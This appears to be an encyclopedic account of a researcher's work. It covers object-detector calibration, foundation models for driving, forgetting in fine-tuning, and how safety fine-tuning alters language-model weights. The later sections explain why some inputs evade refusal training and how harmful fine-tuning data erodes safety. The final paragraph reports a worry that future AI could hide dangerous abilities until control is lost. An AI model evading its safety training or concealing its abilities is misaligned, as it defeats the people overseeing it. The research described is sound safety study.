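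The detector also needs a cut-off score above which it rejects an image, but the data for choosing one contained no unfamiliar images. The researchers made substitutes by blacking out every labelled object. They then chose the cut-off that gave the highest harmonic mean of the share of familiar images accepted and the share of substitutes rejected. The harmonic mean of two shares a and b, 2ab/(a + b), is low if either share is low, so a detector cannot score well by accepting everything.

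### Measuring calibration for boxes

Expected calibration error ignores position, but a box can have the right class and be in the wrong place. Oksuz and colleagues therefore added a measure of how well each box fits. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that the predicted and true boxes share, divided by the total area they cover together. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for boxes that do not touch. For each class, their localisation-aware calibration error is

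LaECE = Σ over bins of (share of detections in the bin) × |average confidence − precision × average IoU|

Precision is the share of boxes that match a real object, and the average IoU covers only those boxes. Suppose the boxes in one bin have an average confidence of 0.9, 80% of them match an object, and the matching boxes have an average IoU of 0.75. Their average confidence should be 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.6, so the detector is overconfident by 0.3.

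This measure has a loophole. Adding useless boxes with zero confidence lowers the average error, because each of them is perfectly calibrated. The standard accuracy measure for detectors, a form of average precision, doesn't penalise such boxes either. Oksuz and colleagues therefore discarded boxes below a confidence threshold and measured accuracy with the localisation-recall-precision error:

LRP = (false boxes + missed objects + sum of location errors) / (false boxes + missed objects + correct boxes)

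The location error of a correct box runs from 0 for a perfect fit to 1 for a box that only just counts as a match. LRP is strict. A detector that finds seven of ten objects, adds one false box and has a location error of 0.4 on each correct box gets an LRP of (1 + 3 + 2.8)/11, or 62%.

The researchers corrected the detector's confidences by fitting a straight line from confidence to box quality for each class. In the general setting, this reduced Faster R-CNN's LaECE from 43.3% to 17.7%. For ATSS, which was already well calibrated, the error rose slightly, from 15.7% to 16.8%.

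The table shows results, in per cent, for detectors with all these additions. "Quality" is the harmonic mean of 1 − LRP and 1 − LaECE, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the other three columns.

| Setting | Detector | Accepting and rejecting | Quality, normal images | Quality, corrupted images | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Faster R-CNN | 87.7 | 38.5 | 26.2 | 39.7 |
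| General | Deformable DETR | 88.9 | 41.7 | 29.6 | 43.5 |
| Driving | Faster R-CNN | 91.0 | 41.5 | 28.8 | 43.0 |
| Driving | ATSS | 85.8 | 43.5 | 30.8 | 44.7 |

Oksuz and colleagues concluded that such detectors need extra care before use where safety matters. But the low scores come mainly from missed, false and badly placed boxes rather than from poor confidence estimates. On normal images, Deformable DETR had a calibration error of only 16.4%, but its LRP error was 72.3%, up from 55.9% on images from the same collection as its training data.

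The high rejection scores in the driving setting are also weak evidence that a detector can recognise an unusual road scene. The unfamiliar images were the same as in the general setting and included wildlife and house numbers, which a detector can separate from road scenes without that ability. In the general setting, some unfamiliar images were everyday photographs much like the training data. Faster R-CNN's success rate was 83.7% on those images, against 99.8% on house numbers.

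### Correcting confidence after training

Other researchers were meanwhile training detectors with an extra loss term that penalises badly calibrated confidences, and they reported that this worked better than correcting a detector after training. *On Calibration of Object Detectors* (Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, 2024) found that the comparisons had been unfair. Selim Kuzucu did the work as an intern with the Oxford team, and Dokania was the last of the four authors. The ECCV conference accepted the paper for a talk.

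One problem was the choice of threshold. The usual tests measured calibration only on boxes with a confidence above 0.30, but measured accuracy on the 100 most confident boxes in each image. Cal-DETR, the leading method with calibration built in, did better than ordinary temperature scaling at 0.30 but worse at every other threshold that Kuzucu and colleagues tried.

The usual tests also fitted the after-training correction on images from a different collection than the test images. On COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, Deformable DETR had a calibration error of 12.8% on the older measure, and Cal-DETR, which builds on it, had 8.7%. A correction fitted on another collection raised Deformable DETR's error to 14.2%, but the same type of correction fitted on COCO images reduced it to 1.3%.

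Finally, the baseline detectors had been trained too little. Earlier papers had used the training schedule designed for COCO on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes about 40 times smaller. With larger images and four times as much training, plain Deformable DETR's error fell from 13.8% to 2.9%. Cal-DETR's error was 4.0% under the same conditions, so the supposed benefit of calibration during training disappeared.

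Kuzucu and colleagues also changed what a detector's confidence should mean. In their example, a photograph of two cars, Deformable DETR's boxes have an IoU of 0.74 for the left car and 0.48 for the right. The older measure counts a box as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5, so the ideal confidences are 1 and 0. Under the team's own 2023 measure, they are 0.74 and 0. Under both measures, a perfectly calibrated detector would report zero confidence in the right-hand box, even though it covers much of a real car. The new measure drops the cut-off and uses the IoU as the target, so the ideal confidences are 0.74 and 0.48. If the detector gave the right-hand box a confidence of 0.9, it would be overconfident by 0.42.

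They proposed two corrections, each fitted separately for every class. Platt scaling uses the formula

corrected confidence = σ(a·σ⁻¹(p) + b)

where p is the original confidence, σ is the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and σ⁻¹ is its inverse. The correction learns the numbers a and b. With a = 0.8 and b = −1, for example, a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.68. Temperature scaling has only the factor a, so it can't shift all confidences up or down. The other correction, isotonic regression, fits any curve that never falls as the original confidence rises. Neither requires retraining the detector.

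The table gives the new calibration error in per cent for Deformable DETR and its variants. The corrupted images have artificial distortions, while Obj45K contains ordinary photographs from another collection.

| Method | COCO | COCO, corrupted | Obj45K | Cityscapes | Cityscapes, fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.7 | 14.6 | 16.4 | 20.3 | 18.5 |
| Cal-DETR | 11.6 | 13.8 | 18.8 | 21.3 | 20.0 |
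| Platt scaling | 9.6 | 12.8 | 17.0 | 9.6 | 11.3 |
| Isotonic regression | 7.7 | 10.7 | 17.2 | 9.0 | 10.0 |

The simple corrections performed clearly better on familiar data and in fog, and accuracy barely changed. But on Obj45K, both were slightly worse than no correction. Kuzucu and colleagues expected this because the corrections are fitted only to images like those in training, but it is a serious limitation for a car driving in new surroundings.

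The improvement for individual boxes was also smaller than the table suggests. The errors above compare averages within each bin, so overconfident boxes can cancel out underconfident ones. On COCO, isotonic regression reduced the average difference between each box's confidence and its IoU only from 27.1 to 23.1 points. Even Co-DETR, the best calibrated of 14 detectors in a wider test, was off by 19.3 points after correction. It found 77.3% of the objects, and 89.9% of its boxes were correct.

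*Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), on finding people in infrared images from drones, accepts the criticism of earlier tests but defends calibration during training in some cases. It argues that a later correction can rescale confidences but cannot repair training that used the wrong definition of a correct box. IoU is a poor definition for tiny objects because small errors reduce it sharply. A box four pixels wide that is off by two pixels horizontally has an IoU of only 0.33, while a 40-pixel box with the same error has an IoU of 0.90. The paper proposes a measure of overlap that depends less on the size of the box.

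### From detectors to driving models

By early 2026 Dokania was working on the whole driving task. Dokania's web page described a role as global lead at Bosch for building vision-language-action models (VLAs), working with teams in several parts of the world and helping to shape Five AI's research. A VLA takes images and text and outputs actions, in this case the path a car should follow. It is a type of foundation model, which is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. They usually adapt it by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific dataset.

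A review by Oksuz, Buburuzan and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models for Trajectory Planning in Autonomous Driving*, covers 37 methods that use foundation models to plan a car's path. All five authors, including Dokania, worked for Bosch. They distinguish three designs for planning systems:

- A modular system has separate parts that find objects, predict their movements and plan a path. Engineers train each part for its own task and define what it passes to the next.
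- An end-to-end system has similar parts but passes internal features between them, so that training can adjust all of them together for the final path.
- A system based on a foundation model usually turns camera images into features that a language model can process alongside text, and the language model then produces the path.

Most systems of the last two types learn by imitation, which means predicting what a human or expert program would do in the same situation.

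In 22 of the 37 methods, the foundation model plans the path itself. It may first write some text about the scene, and the path then depends on that text:

text ~ p(text | X, T), then path ~ p(path | X, T, text)

X stands for the observations, such as camera images, the car's speed and the route, and T is the instruction to the model. The sign ~ means that the model draws its output from the given probabilities. Chain-of-thought reasoning is text that the model generates before the path. It might list the important objects and then state a decision, such as slowing down.

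These methods also differ in how they express the path. Writing a point as text, such as "1.54,0.21", can take nine steps if the model produces one character at a time. AutoVLA instead chooses from 2,048 predefined movements, each lasting half a second. Other models add a component that outputs all the coordinates at once, which is faster but requires changing the model.

In the other 15 methods, the foundation model guides a separate planner:

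path ~ p(path | X, Z)

Here Z is the information from the foundation model, such as a description of the scene or a suggested manoeuvre. Four of the 15 use it only in training. VLM-AD, for example, trains a planner to predict GPT-4o's answers about driving scenes, so the car doesn't need to run GPT-4o. The other 11 also use a foundation model while driving. Of these, FASIONAD++ uses it only when the ordinary planner is uncertain, much as a self-aware detector passes a difficult image to a person.

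### Speed, tests and reliability

Speed is the most immediate obstacle. Oksuz and colleagues put the usual requirement at 10 to 30 decisions per second. They timed SimLingo, a relatively small model with a billion parameters, at 3.6 images per second without reasoning and 0.8 with it. Reasoning had raised SimLingo's score on a simulated driving test only from 84.41 to 85.07. The timings come from a single graphics card and would improve on faster hardware, but even without reasoning, SimLingo would have to run about three times faster to reach 10 decisions per second.

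It is also hard to tell why one model drives better than another. Orion, which has more than seven billion parameters and trained on about seven hours of driving, scored 77.74 on the same test. SimLingo is much smaller but trained on more than 200 hours, and the two also differ in training method. A fair comparison would change one of these factors at a time. Oksuz and colleagues also want tests of reasoning about difficult road scenes. Outside researchers can't easily run such experiments because, by October 2025, none of the 37 methods had released all its code and data for both research and commercial use.

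Moving from simulation to real roads is a further problem. Only three of the models can follow spoken-style instructions such as "change to the left lane", and all three were trained and tested in the CARLA simulator. The detector studies are a reason for caution, since accuracy in them fell sharply even between two collections of real photographs.

Tests of Alpamayo R1, a driving VLA with ten billion parameters that the review does not cover, suggest that written reasoning could help with reliability. Researchers added noise, fog or extreme lighting to the camera images in 1,996 scenarios. When the model's explanation changed, its path moved by 21.8 metres on average, compared with 4.1 metres when the explanation stayed the same. A changed explanation could therefore serve as a warning, much like the uncertainty score of a self-aware detector. However, the researchers could compare each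 explanation with one for the clean image, and a car driving through real fog has no clean image. Turning on the reasoning also improved path accuracy by 11.8% on average, so reasoning may help more than SimLingo's small gain implies.

Fine-tuning can also remove knowledge that a driving model needs. Oksuz and colleagues showed a picture of cows crossing a road to Mini-InternVL, the general model that was fine-tuned on driving data to make SimLingo. It recognised the cows and suggested letting them pass. SimLingo answered that it was not safe to drive but that the route was not busy, and did not mention the cows. This single example does not show how common the problem is. They connect this loss with "concept forgetting", a term from Dokania's earlier research with Jishnu Mukhoti at Oxford on what foundation models lose in fine-tuning.

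## Studies of what fine-tuning changes inside a model, 2023 to 2026

Dokania's research on foundation models began with *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* (Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues, 2023), which studied what such a model forgets when developers fine-tune all its weights for one narrow task. Dokania was the last of its four authors, and the journal TMLR published it in 2024.

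### Concept forgetting

Most of the experiments used CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images. Its image encoder turns an image into a list of features, and its text encoder does the same for text. CLIP can label a new image by finding the class name whose features best match the image's.

Earlier studies of forgetting could retest a network on its original task. CLIP's original data are too broad for that, and developers often keep such data private. Mukhoti and colleagues therefore used a linear probe, which leaves the image encoder fixed and trains only a simple classifier on its features. They measured

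change on dataset D = probe accuracy after fine-tuning − probe accuracy before fine-tuning

where D is a dataset that played no part in the fine-tuning. If the probe's accuracy falls from 90% to 84%, the change is −6 points. A negative value indicates what they call concept forgetting.

They preferred the probe to CLIP's own labelling because fine-tuning can misalign the image encoder with the text encoder even if the image features remain useful. The probe is therefore a lenient test, since a model could pass it and still mislabel images until someone trains a new classifier.

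All six existing fine-tuning methods they tried caused forgetting. The mildest, L2SP, penalises moving the weights away from their original values, much like Riemannian Walk but without scores for each weight's importance. However, two networks can have very different weights and still behave alike. Mukhoti and colleagues therefore applied the penalty to the features instead, in a method called LDIFS:

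loss on the new task + λ · (1/N) Σᵢ ‖Φ(xᵢ) − Φ₀(xᵢ)‖²

Φ(xᵢ) stands for the current model's features for image i, Φ₀(xᵢ) for the original model's features, and N for the number of images. The features come from several layers, because using only the last layer worked much worse. LDIFS needs no images beyond those for the new task.

Each cell in the table shows accuracy on the new task in per cent, followed by the average change on other datasets in points. All three methods started with a classifier already trained on the new task.

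| New task | Standard fine-tuning | L2SP | LDIFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 98.87 / −3.75 | 98.20 / −0.85 | 98.22 / +1.32 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 97.50 / −8.73 | 96.54 / −2.11 | 96.95 / −0.29 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 98.53 / −0.94 | 95.00 / +1.18 | 97.81 / +1.27 |
| Car models (Stanford Cars) | 84.95 / −0.63 | 83.87 / +0.47 | 85.26 / −0.18 |
| ImageNet | 82.12 / −0.87 | 80.78 / −0.10 | 82.21 / +0.35 |

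LDIFS had the best average on other datasets for eight of the ten new tasks, with little loss of accuracy. When standard fine-tuning on traffic signs began with a classifier built from CLIP's text features, the loss on other datasets was 5.90 points instead of 0.94.

LDIFS also reduced forgetting when a model learned several tasks in sequence. After training on house numbers, then CIFAR-10, then aerial photographs, the model had lost 0.41 points on house numbers with LDIFS, compared with 6.46 under standard fine-tuning and 2.78 under the best of five continual learning methods. The test used the definition of forgetting from Riemannian Walk.

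Larger models forgot less. LDIFS also reduced forgetting in three other families of image model, but did not always eliminate it. Mukhoti and colleagues left language models to future work and warned that LDIFS can preserve biases and other unwanted behaviour from the original model.

### An artificial language for safe and unsafe requests

Safety fine-tuning is meant to change some of a model's original behaviour. Developers usually train a chat model in three stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word or piece of a word in a huge amount of text. In instruction fine-tuning, it learns to carry out requests. In safety fine-tuning, it learns to refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones.

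In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024), Jain, Lubana and colleagues examined how safety fine-tuning changes a model's weights. Samyak Jain did the work as an intern with Five AI's Oxford team, and Dokania was the last of seven authors. An earlier version, *What Makes Safety Fine-tuning Methods Safe?* (2024), was a spotlight paper at an ICML workshop. The full paper appeared later that year at NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference.

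Whether a request is harmful depends on how the task and its object combine. "Design a bomb" is unsafe, but "design a cycle" and "provide the history of bombs" are not. Jain and colleagues built an artificial language with the same property. Each input has two task symbols and a string of 15 to 25 symbols that represents the object. A formal grammar, a branching set of rules, generates the string. Each task uses a fixed table to replace every symbol in the string with another. If the first task turns *a* into *c* and the second turns *c* into *f*, the correct answer for *a* is *f*.

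The grammar produces two kinds of object. Of the ten tasks used in safety training, eight are safe and two unsafe for one kind, while two are safe and eight unsafe for the other. An input counts as unsafe if both of its tasks are unsafe for its object, and the model should then refuse by repeating a "null" symbol throughout its output.

The model had about three million parameters in six transformer blocks, the standard building units of language models. Jain and colleagues compared three methods of safety fine-tuning:

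- Supervised safety fine-tuning trains the model only on the preferred answer, which is the null answer for unsafe inputs and the correct string for safe ones.
- Unlearning also pushes the model away from the other answer. It minimises ℓ(preferred) − γ · ℓ(other), where ℓ is the usual cross-entropy loss and γ sets the strength of the push.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) compares the model with a copy from before safety training. It rewards the model for making the preferred answer more likely, and the other answer less likely, than in the copy.

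On ordinary test inputs, all three methods reached at least 98.6% accuracy both in following safe instructions and in refusing unsafe ones, but supervised fine-tuning was the weakest against inputs designed to evade refusal.

Jain and colleagues repeated part of the analysis on Meta's language models Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, and on the chat versions of both. They used 500 safe and 500 unsafe English instructions, each pairing a task with an object. They wrote about 50 by hand, generated the rest with GPT-4, and set aside 100 for evaluation.

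### How safety fine-tuning separates the inputs

A transformer block contains an attention module, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP, which processes each position separately. The numbers that come out of a layer are its activations. For each layer, Jain and colleagues calculated the average activations for safe inputs, μ_S, and for unsafe inputs, μ_U. Then they compared every input x with both averages:

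τ(x) = ‖a(x) − μ_U‖ − ‖a(x) − μ_S‖

Here a(x) is the activation for x, and ‖ ‖ is ordinary distance. An input that lies 9 units from the unsafe average and 4 from the safe one has τ = 5. τ is positive when the input is closer to the safe average and negative when it is closer to the unsafe one.

After safety fine-tuning, the two kinds of input formed separate clusters, especially in the deeper layers. The gap was wider for unlearning and DPO than for supervised fine-tuning. K-means, a clustering method that doesn't use the labels, also separated the inputs in the deeper layers. The Llama chat models showed similar clusters, but the pre-trained Llama-2 did not.

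In the small model, the unsafe cluster also became long and thin. After DPO, one direction accounted for about 62% of the spread of unsafe activations, compared with 12% for safe activations. The artificial language may exaggerate this difference, because every unsafe input has the same correct answer.

To find the cause of the clusters, Jain and colleagues looked at the change in the weights of an MLP layer:

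ΔW = W_ST − W_IT

W_ST contains the weights after safety fine-tuning, W_IT contains those after instruction fine-tuning, and ΔW is W_ST minus W_IT. The researchers found that ΔW mostly adds signals that W_IT could not produce, and does so mainly for unsafe inputs.

An example with two-number inputs shows how this is possible. Suppose the old weights W_IT are the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), which copies the first number and replaces the second with zero. Let ΔW have rows (0, 0) and (0, 1), so that it copies only the second number. Suppose also that the second number is zero for safe inputs and nonzero for unsafe ones.

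| Input | Output of W_IT | Added by ΔW | Output of W_ST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe: (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (0, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Unsafe: (3, 2) | (3, 0) | (0, 2) | (3, 2) |

The old weights give the same output for both inputs. The new weights leave the safe output unchanged and add a second number to the unsafe output, which later layers can use as a signal to refuse. In linear algebra terms, the outputs of ΔW lie in the null space of W_IT transposed, which contains the directions W_IT cannot reach.

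In the real measurements the separation was only approximate, and part of it would arise by chance. The first MLP layer turns 192 numbers into 768, so the old weights cannot produce at least three quarters of the output directions. On a scale where 1 means entirely within those directions, a random direction would score about 0.87. It is therefore more informative to compare the result with a model that received more instruction training instead of safety training, whose weight changes lay much less in those directions.

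Jain and colleagues found more direct evidence that ΔW acts selectively. They measured how strongly each activation entering the layer lined up with the directions to which ΔW responds. The match was clear for unsafe inputs and close to zero for safe ones. Safety fine-tuning also made the model's output less sensitive to small changes in unsafe inputs and more sensitive to small changes in safe ones.

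### Testing the explanation by changing the weights

These measurements show that ΔW and refusal occur together. To test whether ΔW causes refusal, Jain and colleagues scaled the change up or down:

W_α = W_IT + α · ΔW

Setting α = 0 gives the model before safety training, and α = 1 gives the model after it. In the two-number example, α = 1.5 turns the unsafe output into (3, 3) and leaves the safe output at (3, 0). In the small model, increasing α moved the safe and unsafe clusters further apart. For supervised fine-tuning, values above 1 also strengthened refusals with little loss of accuracy on safe inputs, but unlearning and DPO did not benefit in this way. Adding the ΔW from one of these stronger methods to the supervised model also strengthened its refusals.

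This is good evidence that the change in weights causes refusal. The evidence for the role of the null space is weaker, because scaling ΔW enlarges the whole change, including any part outside the null space.

The same analysis may explain why safety training sometimes fails. The model represented inputs that evaded refusal much like safe inputs, so the fine-tuning update ΔW had little effect on them.

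The Llama results support only part of this account. Meta had not released versions with instruction training but no safety training, so Jain and colleagues subtracted the pre-trained weights from those of the chat model. The difference includes the effects of instruction training as well as safety training. Llama-2's internal activations changed more for unsafe requests than for safe ones, and the gap between the clusters grew with α, as in the small model.

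The study also focuses on MLP layers, particularly in the last two blocks of the small model, and examines attention much less. Even Llama-2 7B has more than 2,000 times as many parameters as the small model, and both Llama models are now old. Jain and colleagues wrote in their conference slides that the controlled setting could help "generate plausible hypotheses", and that they had verified only some of their claims on Llama.

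### Later evidence from larger models

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, built on this work with a more realistic test. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct extra safety training, which reduced its average score for harmful answers from 0.65 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Then they found the linear formula that best predicted each activation after training from the same activation before it:

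activation after ≈ M · (activation before) + b

If training had changed nothing, M would be the identity matrix I, which leaves every activation as it is, and b would be zero. The main directions of M − I therefore show what training changed. One dominant direction predicted refusal well in the later layers, which fits the earlier finding of a small, concentrated change. But several smaller directions also mattered, including some that responded to role-play or hypothetical stories. With supervised training, each of the first ten layers had one important direction, and the number peaked around the twentieth layer. The single refusal signal in the two-number example is therefore too simple a picture of a larger model. Meta had already given Llama 3.1 Instruct safety training, so the experiment shows what further training adds to existing safeguards.

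*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) presented a stronger challenge. It examined five Llama and Qwen models to see whether safety has its own set of directions in the weights. If so, developers could protect those directions when fine-tuning a model for something else.

Ponkshe and colleagues found the main directions in which alignment training had changed each model. Then they fine-tuned the models on mathematics problems with some harmful examples mixed in, and kept only parts of the resulting weight change. The table shows the results for Qwen-2.5 3B, whose answers GPT-4o-mini rated for harmfulness from 1 to 5.

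| Version of Qwen-2.5 3B | Accuracy in mathematics | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.61 | 1.47 |
| Only changes along the stronger half of the alignment directions | 0.65 | 1.69 |
| All changes | 0.73 | 1.99 |

The selected directions accounted for a third of the gain in mathematics and about two fifths of the rise in harmfulness. Because they affected both useful and harmful behaviour, a filter based on them could not block the harmful behaviour and keep the useful behaviour. The results were similar when Ponkshe and colleagues derived the directions from safety training alone. Activations for harmful and harmless requests also overlapped, and those for two sets of harmful requests were not always more alike than those for a harmful and a harmless set.

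These findings do not directly contradict those of Jain and colleagues, because directions can respond more strongly to unsafe requests than to safe ones and still be useful for learning mathematics. However, the findings make it doubtful that the clean separation in the small model extends to ordinary language models, where the same weights serve many more purposes. They are also evidence against any simple plan to preserve safety by shielding one part of the weights.

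Researchers have nevertheless continued to build defences around null spaces. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) adds a special layer near the end of a model and measures how much of each activation passes through it. The layer still separated harmful from safe inputs after further training on harmless data, using a threshold that initially blocked 95% of harmful inputs. Because the layer was designed as a safeguard, its success does not show that ordinary safety training works the same way. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) cites another null-space defence, *A guardrail for safety preservation*, which Torr co-wrote without Dokania.

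### Interpretable models and views on AI safety

Dokania was also the fifth of seven authors on *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025), presented at ICML. The paper addresses a problem that makes language models hard to inspect, which is that a single unit often responds to several unrelated concepts. Its model, MoE-X, splits each MLP into eight "experts" and uses two at a time, favouring those with the fewest active units. The model has many units but keeps most of them inactive, so each can have a narrower role.

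Yang and colleagues trained MoE-X on records of chess games and tested how well its active units revealed the position on the board. MoE-X scored 0.840, compared with 0.608 for an ordinary model with the same number of active parameters and 0.734 for a standard mixture of experts. Most of the gain over the standard mixture came from a function that sets negative values to zero, which alone raised the score to 0.829.

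Dokania does not appear to have given a public talk or interview, or written a post, about AI safety. His closest thing to a published position is the conclusion of the safety fine-tuning study, which he wrote with six co-authors. They found, as several earlier studies had, that this training changes a model only minimally, and they saw "a need for rethinking the pipeline" meant to make models safe. In *Samyak Jain*, a profile on the Future of Life Institute's website, Jain goes further, writing that fine-tuning is "not sufficient" to make current language models safer and worrying that future superintelligent systems could hide dangerous abilities until people lose control of them. Dokania has not publicly endorsed that broader warning.
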